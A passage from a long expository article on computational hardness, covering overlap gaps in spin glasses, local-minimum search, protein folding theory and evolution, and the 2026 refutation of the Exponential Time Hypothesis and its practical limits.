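The gap is an obstacle for any stable algorithm, meaning one for which a small change in the couplings changes only a small fraction of the spins in the output. Suppose we gradually replace one set of couplings with an independent set, running the algorithm after every small change. The overlap between the new output and the original one starts at 1. By the end, the two outputs belong to unrelated magnets, and the same kind of count shows that near-optimal states of such magnets have an overlap of at most about 0.51. Since the algorithm is stable, the overlap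 changes gradually and has to pass through the range from 0.52 to 0.92. But no pair of states has an overlap in that range if one is near-optimal for the original couplings and the other for partly replaced ones, so at least one of the outputs was not near-optimal. Every set of couplings along the way is a typical random instance, so no stable algorithm can succeed almost all the time.

Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, strengthened this conclusion for even $p \geq 4$. They considered algorithms that compute each spin as a polynomial in the couplings. If the polynomial's degree grows more slowly than $N$, the algorithm's chance of getting close enough to the minimum tends to zero.

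For some problems, the barrier exactly matches what the best known fast algorithms achieve. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (Mints and Anschuetz, 2026) gives an example from David Gamarnik's 2021 survey. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. In a random network of $n$ nodes with half of all possible links, the largest clique has about $2\log_2 n$ nodes, but the best known fast algorithm finds only about $\log_2 n$. Comparing pairs of solutions shows that stable algorithms cannot get beyond $1.71\log_2 n$, and comparing larger groups lowers this limit to $\log_2 n$.

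An earlier theorem of Huang and Sellke gives a similar match for $p$-spin models, including mixtures with several values of $p$. According to Montanari's survey, extensions of the 2018 algorithm reach the energy given by a relaxed version of Parisi's formula, and the theorem shows that no algorithm can do better if its outputs on two related sets of couplings have a predictable overlap. Many standard methods meet this condition.

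Huang and Sellke's argument uses the fact that Montanari's algorithm can be forked. Pausing it partway and nudging it in two different random directions produces two states with the same energy and any desired overlap. Repeated forks produce a whole tree of states at that energy. Huang and Sellke showed that any algorithm with predictable overlaps that got past the threshold would have to produce such a tree when run on a suitable family of related magnets, and that no such trees exist beyond the threshold.

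The threshold can be very close to the minimum. In the spherical version of the model, spins are real numbers whose squares add up to $N$. For $p=3$, the threshold is $-2\sqrt{2/3}$, or about −1.633 per spin, and the ground state is at about −1.657. Fast algorithms therefore reach about 98.5% of the ground-state energy, and getting closer appears to be hard. *Tight Low Degree Hardness for Optimizing Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* (2025) extends this barrier to low-degree polynomials.

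### Easy problems that have an overlap gap

Proving that a random problem has an overlap gap rules out only stable algorithms, whereas proving that a problem is NP-hard in the worst case rules out every polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP. Mints and Anschuetz, following Gamarnik, describe the two kinds of proof as analogous, which overstates the significance of an overlap gap.

Magnets provide a counterexample. If every interaction involves three spins and some state satisfies them all, finding such a state amounts to solving a system of linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, does this in about $N^3$ steps, whether or not the solutions have an overlap gap. The gap doesn't prevent this because the method isn't stable, meaning that changing a single equation can change a large share of the solution.

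An easy problem can have an overlap gap even without the algebra in that example. In *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, Li and Schramm (2024) found one in the problem of finding the shortest path between two points in a network, as satellite navigation does. If some of the links in a sparse random network change, the new shortest path is typically either the same as the old one or almost completely different. Stable algorithms therefore fail, although other algorithms find the path quickly.

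Koehler and Shin then showed that this gap depends on how one states the problem. They looked for a tree containing the shortest paths from the starting point to every other node, instead of a single path. As the network changes, the tree's overlap with the original falls smoothly from 1 to 0. The two versions are equally easy for a computer, but only the single-path version has a gap. So a gap in the usual description of a spin glass doesn't rule out another description without one.

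Huang and Sellke propose distinguishing the cases by the probability that the gap is absent, which shrinks very slowly as a random network grows in the shortest-path problem but is exponentially small in a spin glass. They suggest that the required running time may grow as this probability shrinks, which would mean exponential time for the spin glass but not for the shortest path. They acknowledge that Gaussian elimination breaks this pattern too. They also rely on a common rule of thumb, which has known exceptions, that polynomials of degree $D$ are about as powerful as algorithms that run for $e^D$ steps.

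Isolated solutions are not enough to make a problem hard either. In the binary perceptron, the task is to choose $N$ signs that satisfy a long list of random inequalities. Almost every solution is thought to be far from all the others, and this has been proved for one version of the problem. Yet fast algorithms solve it when there are few enough inequalities. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, proved that a stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one, so it must be finding the rare solutions that have others nearby. The difficulty depends on whether any solutions are accessible, even if they are a tiny minority.

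There is therefore substantial but indirect evidence that fast algorithms can't reach the minimum of a $p$-spin model. The positive result for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is better supported, since it needs only one assumption about the model and none about what other algorithms can do.

### Finding a local minimum

A physical system may settle into a local minimum without getting near the global one. The obvious way to find a local minimum is descent, which means flipping spins one at a time, each flip lowering the energy, until no single flip would lower it further. Descent always stops, because each flip lowers the energy and there are finitely many states.

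If all $M$ bonds have the same strength $J$, descent stops after at most $M$ flips, because each flip lowers the energy by at least $2J$ and the energy always lies between $-MJ$ and $MJ$. When the strengths differ enormously, however, one can design magnets in which descent takes exponentially many flips.

Other methods may not find a local minimum quickly. In 1988 David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined PLS, for "polynomial local search", as the class of problems where the goal is to find any local minimum and a computer can quickly check whether a state has a better neighbour. Alejandro Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that local maximum cut, which is the same as finding a local minimum of a spin glass, is among the hardest problems in PLS, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. PLS problems are probably not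 NP-hard, though. A local minimum always exists, so if finding one were NP-hard, every "no" answer to an NP problem would have a short proof, which most theorists doubt.

As with ground states, a little random noise tends to remove the difficult cases. Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced, measures how long an algorithm takes on the worst possible instance after a little random noise is added to its numbers. Omer Angel, Sébastien Bubeck, Yuval Peres and Fan Wei proved in 2017 that if every pair of spins has a noisy coupling, descent almost always reaches a local minimum within polynomially many flips. Noise makes it very unlikely that a long run of flips lowers the energy by only a tiny amount, so descent soon reaches a point where no flip can lower it further. For networks in which only some pairs interact, Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin had already proved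 a slightly weaker bound on the number of flips, $N$ to a power proportional to $\log N$.

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is the case where the couplings are pure noise, so descent finds a local minimum in polynomial time. The expected number of local minima grows exponentially with $N$. *Local optima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues, 2017) calculates the rate of this growth and the typical energy of the minima.

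But in a local minimum, flipping some of the spins can raise the energy by almost nothing. Huang and Sellke studied stable local minima, in which every flip raises the energy by at least some fixed amount, however large the magnet is. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has exponentially many of these as well. Huang and Sellke proved that an algorithm whose output responds smoothly to the couplings has an exponentially small chance of finding one. For polynomials of degree growing more slowly than $N$, the chance also tends to zero. Both results hold even if a small fraction of the spins are exempt from the stability condition. By the rule of thumb about degree and running time, finding a stable local minimum could take exponential time, about as long as trying every state.

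The proof again changes the couplings step by step, but this time the steps are very small. The slightly altered magnets almost certainly have no stable minimum at a medium distance from the algorithm's first output. After enough steps, they have none close to it either. To still be a stable minimum, the output would have to jump far away, which a stable algorithm cannot do.

This result is consistent with the fast descent theorem. It suggests that the minima descent reaches are of the precarious kind, as physicists had long expected, but doesn't quite prove this, because a long descent may be neither smooth nor equivalent to a low-degree polynomial.

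A second theorem by Huang and Sellke is closer to physics. It concerns Langevin dynamics, in which the system moves toward lower energy while heat perturbs it at random. In spherical spin glasses without a magnetic field, the probability that this process is in a stable well at any fixed time is exponentially small in the system size $N$. The time can be arbitrarily long, provided it does not increase with $N$. This condition is reasonable for a piece of metal, because experiments don't run longer when the sample has more atoms. The absence of a field matters because in a strong enough field the same dynamics quickly reaches the global minimum.

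So a system that can't find its global minimum may not settle securely into a local one either. In these models it keeps drifting among barely stable states. This fits the slow ageing of real spin glasses, although real magnets have short-range interactions that the theorems do not cover. Levinthal's explanation of folding relied on a secure local minimum, which could be as hard to find as the exact ground state if protein chains were like the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. His explanation therefore requires proteins to differ from random magnets, as does the view that they reach the global minimum.

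## Why evolved proteins fold when random chains mostly do not

If proteins must differ from random magnets, we need to know how a random chain would behave. In *Protein Folding and Spin Glass*, Rao and Bhattacharjee compared chains with magnets explicitly by treating the direction of each link as a spin. If the sequence has correlations of a certain kind, pairs of spins have random couplings that weaken as the spins get farther apart along the chain. A cruder model that ignores geometry entirely has proved more useful for proteins.

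### A chain with random energies

*Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding* (Bryngelson and Wolynes, 1987) applies the random energy model from spin glass theory to proteins. The model draws each conformation's energy independently from a normal distribution with mean $\bar E$ and standard deviation $\Delta E$. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for a compact chain than for a magnet on a lattice, because rotating a single residue brings very different parts of the chain together. It would be a poor assumption for the magnet, where flipping one spin affects only a few bonds.

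Suppose the chain has $e^{S_0/k_B}$ conformations, where $S_0$ is its conformational entropy and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The expected number of conformations with energy near $E$ is roughly

$$\exp\left[\frac{S_0}{k_B}-\frac{(E-\bar E)^2}{2\,\Delta E^2}\right].$$

This drops below one when $E$ is more than $\Delta E\sqrt{2S_0/k_B}$ below the mean, so the ground state is at about that depth.

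At temperature $T$, a chain in equilibrium occupies a state of energy $E$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$. Multiplying this by the number of states gives a peak at the energy $\bar E-\Delta E^2/k_BT$, which falls as the chain cools. It meets the ground state at the glass temperature $T_g$, where

$$k_BT_g=\frac{\Delta E}{\sqrt{2S_0/k_B}}.$$

Below this temperature the chain has no lower states to move into, and it freezes into one of the few at the bottom.

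Bryngelson and colleagues estimate that the backbone of a fully compact chain has about 1.5 conformations per residue. A chain of 100 residues then has $1.5^{100}$, or about $4\times10^{17}$, compact conformations, and $S_0/k_B$ is about 41. The chain's ground-state energy is nine standard deviations below the mean, and $k_BT_g$ is $\Delta E/9$.

Just above the ground state, the number of states grows by a factor of $e$ for every $k_BT_g$ of energy. The second-lowest state is therefore only about $k_BT_g$ higher on average, however long the chain is, and it usually has a completely different shape. Such states can trap the chain, and escape takes longer as the temperature falls. At $T_g$ the escape time reaches about $e^{S_0/k_B}$ steps, which is how long Levinthal's exhaustive search would take if it were limited to compact shapes.

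A typical random chain therefore fails to fold both above and below $T_g$. Above $T_g$ it can change shape but does not stay in its ground state, while below $T_g$ it would stay there but can't find it in time. Bryngelson and Wolynes describe a solution of identical chains in the frozen phase, in which each molecule would have a definite shape but different molecules would have different shapes.

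### Minimal frustration

Bryngelson and Wolynes proposed that natural proteins avoid this problem because their native contacts are systematically stronger than the average contact, while their other possible contacts are as random as in any chain. They called this the principle of minimal frustration. As evidence, they noted that local hydrogen bonding and overall packing are compatible in known structures. If the two often conflicted, methods that predict a protein's helices from its sequence would fail badly.

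When native contacts are stronger than random ones, the average energy falls as the chain comes to resemble its native state, which gives the energy landscape its funnel shape. The random contacts make the sides of the funnel bumpy.

The model also shows how much lower the native energy $E_N$ must be. Above $T_g$, the misfolded states together have a free energy of $\bar E-\Delta E^2/(2k_BT)-TS_0$. The folding temperature $T_f$ is where this equals $E_N$, if we neglect the small entropy of the native state. With $r=T_f/T_g$, the condition becomes

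$$\bar E-E_N=\frac12\left(r+\frac1r\right)\Delta E\sqrt{\frac{2S_0}{k_B}}.$$

For $r=1$, the native state is just the ground state of a typical random chain. *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* explains that for $r>1$, there are temperatures at which the native state is stable but a random trap is not.

Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai (1995) reported an estimate of 1.6 for the ratio in real proteins, based on data from a small helical protein. The amount of helix in the collapsed but unfolded chain gave its conformational entropy, the thermodynamics at the folding temperature gave the slope of the funnel, and measurements of how fast the collapsed chain moves gave the roughness. Model chains made of three kinds of bead have the same ratio.

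With $r=1.6$, the native state needs to be only 11% further below the mean than the ground state of a typical random chain. The chance that a random chain has a state this low is roughly

$$\exp\left[-\frac{S_0}{4k_B}\left(r-\frac1r\right)^2\right],$$

or about one in 15,000 for 100 residues. This is very sensitive to the ratio, and $r=2$ would make it one in eight billion. The ratio itself is uncertain. Heat measurements on a plant storage protein in bulk suggest about 1.3, probably an underestimate for single molecules in water, while the sharpness with which small proteins unfold suggests that it could exceed 6. All of these are above 1, as the theory requires, but they don't establish how rare foldable sequences are.

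Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two chains of 27 beads on a cubic lattice. Each chain has two types of bead. Contacts between beads of the same type are strong, with energy −3, and contacts between different types are weak, with energy −1. The most compact shapes are cubes with 28 contacts. The first chain can fold so that all 28 are strong, for an energy of −84, and one of its low-energy states, at −78, shares 26 contacts with this fold. The second chain's best fold has four weak contacts and an energy of −76, and a state at −72 shares only nine contacts with it. To get from that state to the best fold, the chain must undo most of its structure. In simulations, only the first chain folds well.

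To fold, a chain needs a low-energy shape that it can reach. Bryngelson and colleagues also describe simulations by Leopold, Montal and Onuchic of two model sequences. One quickly found its global energy minimum, but the other did not find its own in several long runs. The first sequence's minimum had many easy connections to other low-energy shapes, while the second's had few. Because a chain can't pass through itself, two similar shapes may be many moves apart.

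### What this implies about NP-hardness

Bryngelson and colleagues take NP-completeness to mean that some amino-acid sequences cannot reach their global energy minimum in a reasonable time, either in a computer or in nature. This assumes that P ≠ NP, that computers can simulate nature efficiently, and that the hardness proof applies to real energies. Even then, the argument can't be used to identify a particular chain of 100 residues that would fail to reach its minimum.

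Natural selection has been compared to an airline. Finding the shortest tour of many cities is hard, but an airline can avoid the problem by sending everyone through a hub. Some magnets likewise have ground states that are easy to find. To construct one, one can choose any pattern of up and down spins, then make each bond aligning if its two spins are equal in the pattern and opposing if they differ. The bonds may look like a random mixture, but the pattern satisfies them all, so the ground state is easy to find.

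Such magnets are extremely rare. A connected network of $N$ spins and $M$ bonds has $2^M$ possible patterns of bond signs, and only $2^{N-1}$ of them are free of frustration. For a cubic lattice of 1,000 spins, that is fewer than one in $10^{500}$. According to the random energy model, proteins only need less frustration than usual. They would be extremely unlikely if they had to be free of it.

### How much bias is enough

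Zwanzig and colleagues calculated how strongly a chain must favour its native state in order to fold in time. Their chain has $N$ bonds, each either correct or incorrect. An incorrect bond becomes correct at a rate $k_1$, and a correct one becomes incorrect at a rate $k_0$, regardless of the other bonds. If each bond has $\nu$ incorrect states, all with an energy penalty $U$, the ratio of the rates is

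$$K=\frac{k_0}{k_1}=\nu e^{-U/k_BT}.$$

A bond is correct for a fraction $1/(1+K)$ of the time, so all $N$ bonds are correct together for a fraction $(1+K)^{-N}$. Each visit to the fully correct state lasts $1/(Nk_0)$ on average, since a change in any bond ends it. For long chains, the average time to reach this state is therefore

$$\tau\approx\frac{(1+K)^N}{Nk_0}.$$

They took $N=100$, $\nu=2$ and $k_1=10^9$ per second. With no penalty, $K=2$ and the search takes about $8\times10^{28}$ years. A penalty of $2k_BT$, twice the typical thermal energy, reduces $K$ to 0.27 and the time to about one second. The time still grows exponentially with chain length, but each added bond multiplies it by 1.27 instead of 3. With the same penalty, a chain of 200 bonds would take almost 400 years.

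This model chain visits the correct state about once a second but stays for only 37 picoseconds, so it doesn't behave much like a protein. To spend half its time in that state, it would need a penalty of about $5.7k_BT$, and it would then fold within about ten nanoseconds. Many real proteins are stable yet take milliseconds or longer to fold, and a model with independent bonds can't reproduce that combination.

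The calculation also assumes that each bond favours its native state regardless of the other bonds. A computer could find the ground state of such a chain immediately by choosing the best state for each bond separately. NP-hard instances are hard because the bonds' preferences conflict. Zwanzig and colleagues showed that a modest bias is enough to make folding much faster than Levinthal's count implies, but a protein has such a bias only if its sequence is minimally frustrated.

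Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020) argue in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* that a funnel alone doesn't adequately explain folding. Proteins fold even when the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. At that point almost every molecule is in one state or the other, so a barrier must separate them. If the chain had to lose all its conformational freedom before native contacts lowered its energy, the barrier would grow in proportion to the number of residues, $L$, and long chains would never fold.

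Their solution is that the native structure grows as a compact piece, with the rest of the chain still disordered. Inside the piece, the energy gained compensates for the entropy lost. Residues on its surface have only some of their native neighbours, so the barrier grows with the surface area, which is proportional to $L^{2/3}$. This gives a folding time of about

$$t\approx\tau_0\exp\left[(1\pm0.5)\,L^{2/3}\right],$$

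where $\tau_0$ is the time a residue takes to join the growing structure, up to about 10 nanoseconds. The range reflects how many loops of chain must stick out of the folded part. With $\tau_0$ at 10 nanoseconds, a chain of 100 residues takes between half a millisecond and 12 days. In a cell the native state is more stable than the unfolded one, which can shorten the time by up to five orders of magnitude.

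The exact layer-by-layer method for a cubic spin glass also takes time exponential in $N^{2/3}$. Much as in protein folding, the time depends on the size of a surface that cuts through a solid. Such a time grows faster than any polynomial, but proteins are short, so they could still finish folding even if the problem is hard. Ivankov and Finkelstein put the practical limit at around 500 residues. Longer proteins usually consist of several domains that fold more or less separately.

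Their formula applies only if the native state has much lower energy than every misfolded alternative. Minimal frustration provides this energy gap, so the surface argument explains why natural proteins fold quickly but does not show that arbitrary sequences would.

### Tests on sequences that nobody selected

For short HP chains, a computer can find every ground state by listing all the shapes. *Penalty-free quantum optimization applied to lattice protein folding* (Gellersen, Irbäck and colleagues, 2026) cites enumerations in which about 2% of sequences of up to 30 beads on the square lattice have a unique ground state. At 30 beads, that is about 20 million of the billion possible sequences. The rest have several shapes tied for the lowest energy, as HPPHPPH does, so even a perfect search would not find a single native state for them.

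The 2% figure partly reflects the HP model rather than proteins themselves. Energies in the model are whole numbers, so ties are common, and a larger alphabet with more varied energies would break many of them. The enumeration also checks only whether a sequence has a unique ground state. A protein must also reach that state in a reasonable time, which may be impossible for some sequences.

Andrej Šali, Eugene Shakhnovich and Martin Karplus tested the other in 1994 by simulating 200 chains of 27 beads with random contact energies. Thirty quickly found their lowest-energy shape, and these had a larger energy gap between that shape and the alternatives than the rest did. This supports the theory, but since 15% of the random chains folded, a chain of 27 beads doesn't have to be very unusual to fold.

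Laboratory experiments are harder to interpret, because they rarely measure folding directly. Bryngelson and colleagues concluded from the experiments available in 1995 that reliable folding is uncommon and that a chain usually has multiple folded structures. In one such experiment, Alan Davidson and Robert Sauer made bacteria produce proteins of 80 to 100 residues, composed mostly of glutamine, leucine and arginine in random order. About 5% of the proteins built up to easily detectable levels. Bacteria tend to destroy unfolded chains, so this was a rough test for structure. The three proteins they purified had helices and resisted digestion, and one unfolded sharply, as natural proteins do. But the molecules stuck together in groups and hardly dissolved without a denaturant, a chemical that loosens protein structure.

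Thomas LaBean and colleagues found in 2011 that many random chains of 71 residues, made from all twenty amino acids, were compact, contained helices or sheets, and unfolded cooperatively. They concluded that these properties don't require natural selection. Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak applied a stricter test in 2001, searching about $6\times10^{12}$ proteins with 80 random positions for any that bound ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four unrelated families of ATP-binding proteins and estimated that one in $10^{11}$ random proteins binds ATP.

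These numbers can't be combined into a single estimate of the fraction of random sequences that fold. Survival in a bacterium is too lenient a test, because a chain can survive without having one definite structure. Binding ATP is too strict, because most proteins that fold don't bind it. Collapse and some helix appear to be common in random sequences, while a single stable structure is rarer, as expected from the random energy model. But the experiments don't yet test the model's prediction of how rare such structures are.

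### Folding in ordered units

Many biochemists doubt that proteins fold through a funnel with countless routes. In *How Do Proteins Fold?*, Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) set out a rival account in which units of about 20 to 30 residues, called foldons, always fold in the same order, each helping the next to form.

The main evidence comes from hydrogen exchange. Researchers start with an unfolded protein in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, has replaced certain backbone hydrogen atoms. As the protein folds in ordinary water, exposed parts swap their deuterium for hydrogen, while parts that have already folded keep theirs. Stopping the process at different times shows which parts fold first. In cytochrome c, a protein that carries electrons, the same intermediates appeared in the same order. Ribonuclease H gave a similar result.

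Bustamante and colleagues also argue that a landscape with a huge number of routes should have a huge number of traps, many of them low in energy with few native contacts. They point to proteins that still fold after researchers join their two ends and cut the chain somewhere else. Their folding is easier to understand if the units survive intact.

Supporters of the funnel can cite other experiments. Many small proteins fold in an all-or-none way without detectable intermediates, which *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* presents as a challenge to stepwise folding. The evidence from cytochrome c is also ambiguous. Wolynes and colleagues cite studies in which changing one residue eliminated the protein's intermediates, and they infer that the intermediates are side effects of a rough landscape and don't guide folding.

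Hydrogen exchange can't settle this because it averages over many molecules that are never perfectly synchronized. Bustamante and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent intermediates might be shifts in the mixture of unfolded shapes rather than distinct states. They suggest following single molecules, held between two beads by laser light. In such an experiment on calmodulin, a protein with four similar parts, researchers saw several partly folded states and a misfolded one. It is still unknown whether a given protein goes through the same states in the same order every time.

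If foldons exist, they would make Levinthal's search much smaller. A unit of 25 residues, each with three possible shapes, has $3^{25}$, or about $8.5\times10^{11}$, conformations. At the textbook rate of $10^{13}$ conformations a second, a protein could try them all in less than a tenth of a second, and four such units one after another in about a third of a second. Rose, in *Protein folding*, similarly concludes that there is no paradox if one starts from cooperative units instead of a random chain.

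Dividing a protein into units shortens the search only if the units can fold one at a time. Each must settle into its final shape using only its own interactions and those with units that have already formed. A random sequence may not fold this way, because the best shape for one stretch may be incompatible with the best shape for the next. The foldon account therefore also requires sequences with unusually little conflict, though here the conflict is between units rather than individual residues. The two sides disagree about the route a protein takes, but neither account implies that arbitrary chains are easy to fold.

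### What evolution had to find

If foldable sequences are special, evolution had to find them, which is also a search problem. Biologists picture this search on a fitness landscape, where each genotype's height is its fitness and neighbouring genotypes differ by one mutation. $L$ genes with two variants each give $2^L$ genotypes. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* credits Sewall Wright with proposing this picture in 1932 and observing that a population can get stuck on a peak that is not the highest. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* argues from results on random landscapes that populations are likely to get stuck this way when the landscape is complex.

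Artem Kaznatcheev proved in 2019 that evolution may not even reach a local fitness peak in a feasible time. When each gene's contribution to fitness depends on at least two other genes, finding a local peak is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class that includes finding a local minimum of a spin glass. Unless all those problems can be solved quickly, no evolutionary process can find a peak quickly on some landscapes, including processes that sometimes accept harmful mutations.

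Without relying on that assumption, Kaznatcheev constructed fitness landscapes with a single peak and no valleys to cross, where a population that climbs by one beneficial mutation after another can need exponentially many steps to reach the peak.

These are worst-case results about specially constructed landscapes, and Kaznatcheev left open how common such landscapes are in nature. As with magnets, random noise could make the worst cases rare. More importantly, a protein only has to fold fast enough and stay folded long enough to be useful, and it can do that without being at a fitness peak. For this reason, Bryngelson and colleagues expected evolution to leave some frustration in place, as long as it did no serious harm.

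The random energy model with $r=1.6$ gives an estimate that one in 15,000 random chains of 100 residues would meet that standard, so blind trial could easily find one. For 300 residues the figure is about one in four trillion, so long proteins would be much harder to find this way. Evolution could have avoided most of that search by joining short sequences that already folded, as Bustamante and colleagues suggest. A useful protein must do more than fold, and Keefe and Szostak's figure of one in $10^{11}$ gives some idea of how much rarer this makes useful proteins.

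Evolution also doesn't have to calculate how a sequence will fold. The cell makes the chain, and if the chain fails to reach a working shape in time, the organism may leave fewer descendants. Selection can therefore eliminate hard instances of the folding problem without anyone solving them. But selection acts only on the shape the chain reaches, so it can't distinguish a native state that is the global energy minimum from one that lies above a deeper minimum the chain can't reach.

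## What computers and quantum annealers solve at realistic sizes

NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows as instances get larger without limit, but most natural proteins have only a few hundred residues. A method that would fail on a million residues could still be good enough for 300. Conversely, an algorithm whose running time grows slowly may still be too slow to use at that size.

### Folding in less than exponential time

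In 2004 Bin Fu and Wei Wang published an exact algorithm for the HP model that takes $2^{O(n^{1-1/d}\log n)}$ steps for a chain of $n$ beads in $d$ dimensions. Any fold on a two-dimensional grid has a narrow strip that contains at most $1.129\sqrt n$ beads (19 for a chain of 300) and leaves no more than two thirds of the beads on either side. No chain link or contact joins a bead on one side directly to a bead on the other, so once the algorithm has fixed the beads on the strip, it can fold the two sides separately, dividing each in the same way.

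The algorithm has to try every way of filling the strip. Each of the strip's $k$ points could hold any of the $n$ beads, so there are up to $n^k=2^{k\log_2 n}$ fillings, which accounts for the logarithm in the exponent. In three dimensions the strip becomes a slab with about $n^{2/3}$ points. The layer-by-layer method for cubic spin glasses also has $n^{2/3}$ in the exponent, but no logarithm, because each lattice point holds a spin with two possible values.

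If the constant hidden in the $O$ is one, the algorithm takes about $2^{369}$ steps for 300 beads in three dimensions, since $300^{2/3}\approx44.8$ and $\log_2 300\approx8.2$. No computer could carry out that many steps. The number is also larger than $2^n$, which is $2^{300}$ here, and the formula drops below $2^n$ only when $n^{1/3}$ exceeds $\log_2 n$, which happens near $n=1{,}000$. Listing every shape would take even more steps, because a chain of 300 beads has about $2^{668}$ self-avoiding shapes on the cubic lattice.

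For the square lattice, *A Multi-Dimensional Width-Bounded Geometric Separator and its Applications to Protein Folding* gives an improved algorithm that takes $O(n^{5.563\sqrt n})$ steps. If the constant hidden in this bound is one, the bound is about $2^{793}$ steps at 300 beads, while the number of shapes is about $2^{421}$. The bound doesn't beat listing all the shapes until the chain has about 1,900 beads. The true constant may be larger than one, which would raise that length.

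### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis had been the standard reason for thinking that algorithms like Fu and Wang's could not get much faster. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps. If true, this would have implied P ≠ NP. Earlier algorithms had only lowered $c$. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 that takes about $1.618^n$ steps instead of $2^n$.

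The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 bring the exponent below $cn$ for every constant $c > 0$, once $n$ is large enough. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) without human input. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an elementary 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

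Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how the gain arises. Anthropic's method turns a formula into a network of $K$ nodes, with a string of bits on the link between each pair, and merges the nodes in groups. Each extra level of merging squares the number of nodes the method can handle and divides the work exponent per bit by about $\sqrt2$. Squaring $K$ doubles $\log K$, so this exponent falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log K}$. Making it a hundred times smaller requires $\log K$ to be ten thousand times larger.

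OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms have no practical use because any advantage they offer begins at impossibly large input sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version of its algorithm with the best bound is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. For the version in the main text, the threshold is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The observable universe has about $2^{266}$ atoms. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, even after several improvements, beats the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only above about $2^{8.6\times10^9}$ variables, and that no algorithm of the same general design could do so below about $2^{6000}$.

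In theory, though, the refutation removes the support for hundreds of lower bounds. Fortnow's examples in Computational Complexity include the claims that finding the largest clique in a network of $n$ nodes takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, and that finding a clique of $k$ nodes can't be done much faster than by trying all groups of $k$. A stronger version of the hypothesis is also refuted. It had supported lower bounds on problems already solvable in polynomial time, such as searching $n$ lists of bits for two that have no 1 in the same place. All these bounds may still be true, but they need a new justification.

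*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing the exponential time hypothesis with the older, weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It says that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithms are too slow to violate it. Brunner and colleagues proved that most of the old lower bounds still hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ into an instance of another problem with size about $s^b$, the hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves that problem in $2^{L^{1/b-\varepsilon}}$ steps on instances of size $L$.

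Their rule makes it possible to compare the hardness proofs for magnets and proteins. In the circuit-board construction for two-layer spin glasses, the number of spins grows as the square of the number of nodes, and the number of nodes can be proportional to the size of the formula, so $b=2$. The hypothesis therefore rules out an algorithm that takes $2^{N^{0.49}}$ steps for $N$ spins. Working through the two layers column by column takes $2^{O(\sqrt N)}$ steps, so there is little room for improvement in the worst case.

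For the HP model on the square lattice, the number of beads in Crescenzi and colleagues' construction grows at least as fast as the 70th power of the number of nodes. The rule can therefore exclude running times only up to about $2^{N^{1/70}}$ steps for $N$ beads, and for a chain of 300 beads $N^{1/70}$ is about 1.1. So the proof gives no reason to think that any chain of that length is hard to fold, though a reduction that used fewer beads might.

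Majdoddin notes that the method used in the refutation can also count how many assignments satisfy exactly $j$ clauses, for every $j$, in $2^{O(m/\sqrt{\log m})}$ steps for $m$ clauses. A bond between two spins in a magnet can be written as two clauses. Both hold if the bond is satisfied, and only one holds if it isn't. The method therefore finds the magnet's ground-state energy in less than exponential time if all bonds have the same strength and no spin has more than a fixed number of them, even on networks that don't divide into boxes.

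Other NP-hard problems gain nothing, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. Fortnow gives the travelling salesman problem as an example. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies a common obstacle, the requirement that a solution be connected. Writing this requirement in the natural way takes about $n\log n$ variables, and the factor of $\log n$ eliminates the saving. A formula that records which lattice point each bead of a protein occupies would have the same drawback, and Fu and Wang's algorithm is faster in any case.

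The NP-hardness results are unaffected because the reductions in the earlier sections do not use the hypothesis. A polynomial-time algorithm for folding or for spin glasses would still imply P = NP.

### Solvers that prove their answers

Algorithms without good guarantees do much better in practice. In a 1995 blind test, one group designed ten HP chains of 48 beads on the cubic lattice, each meant to fold into a particular compact shape. They sent only the sequences to Kaizhi Yue, Ken Dill and colleagues in San Francisco, whose program found the global energy minimum of all ten in minutes to hours. For nine of the chains, this minimum was lower than the energy of the intended shape. Each chain had between a thousand and a million ground states, so finding one did not identify a unique native state.

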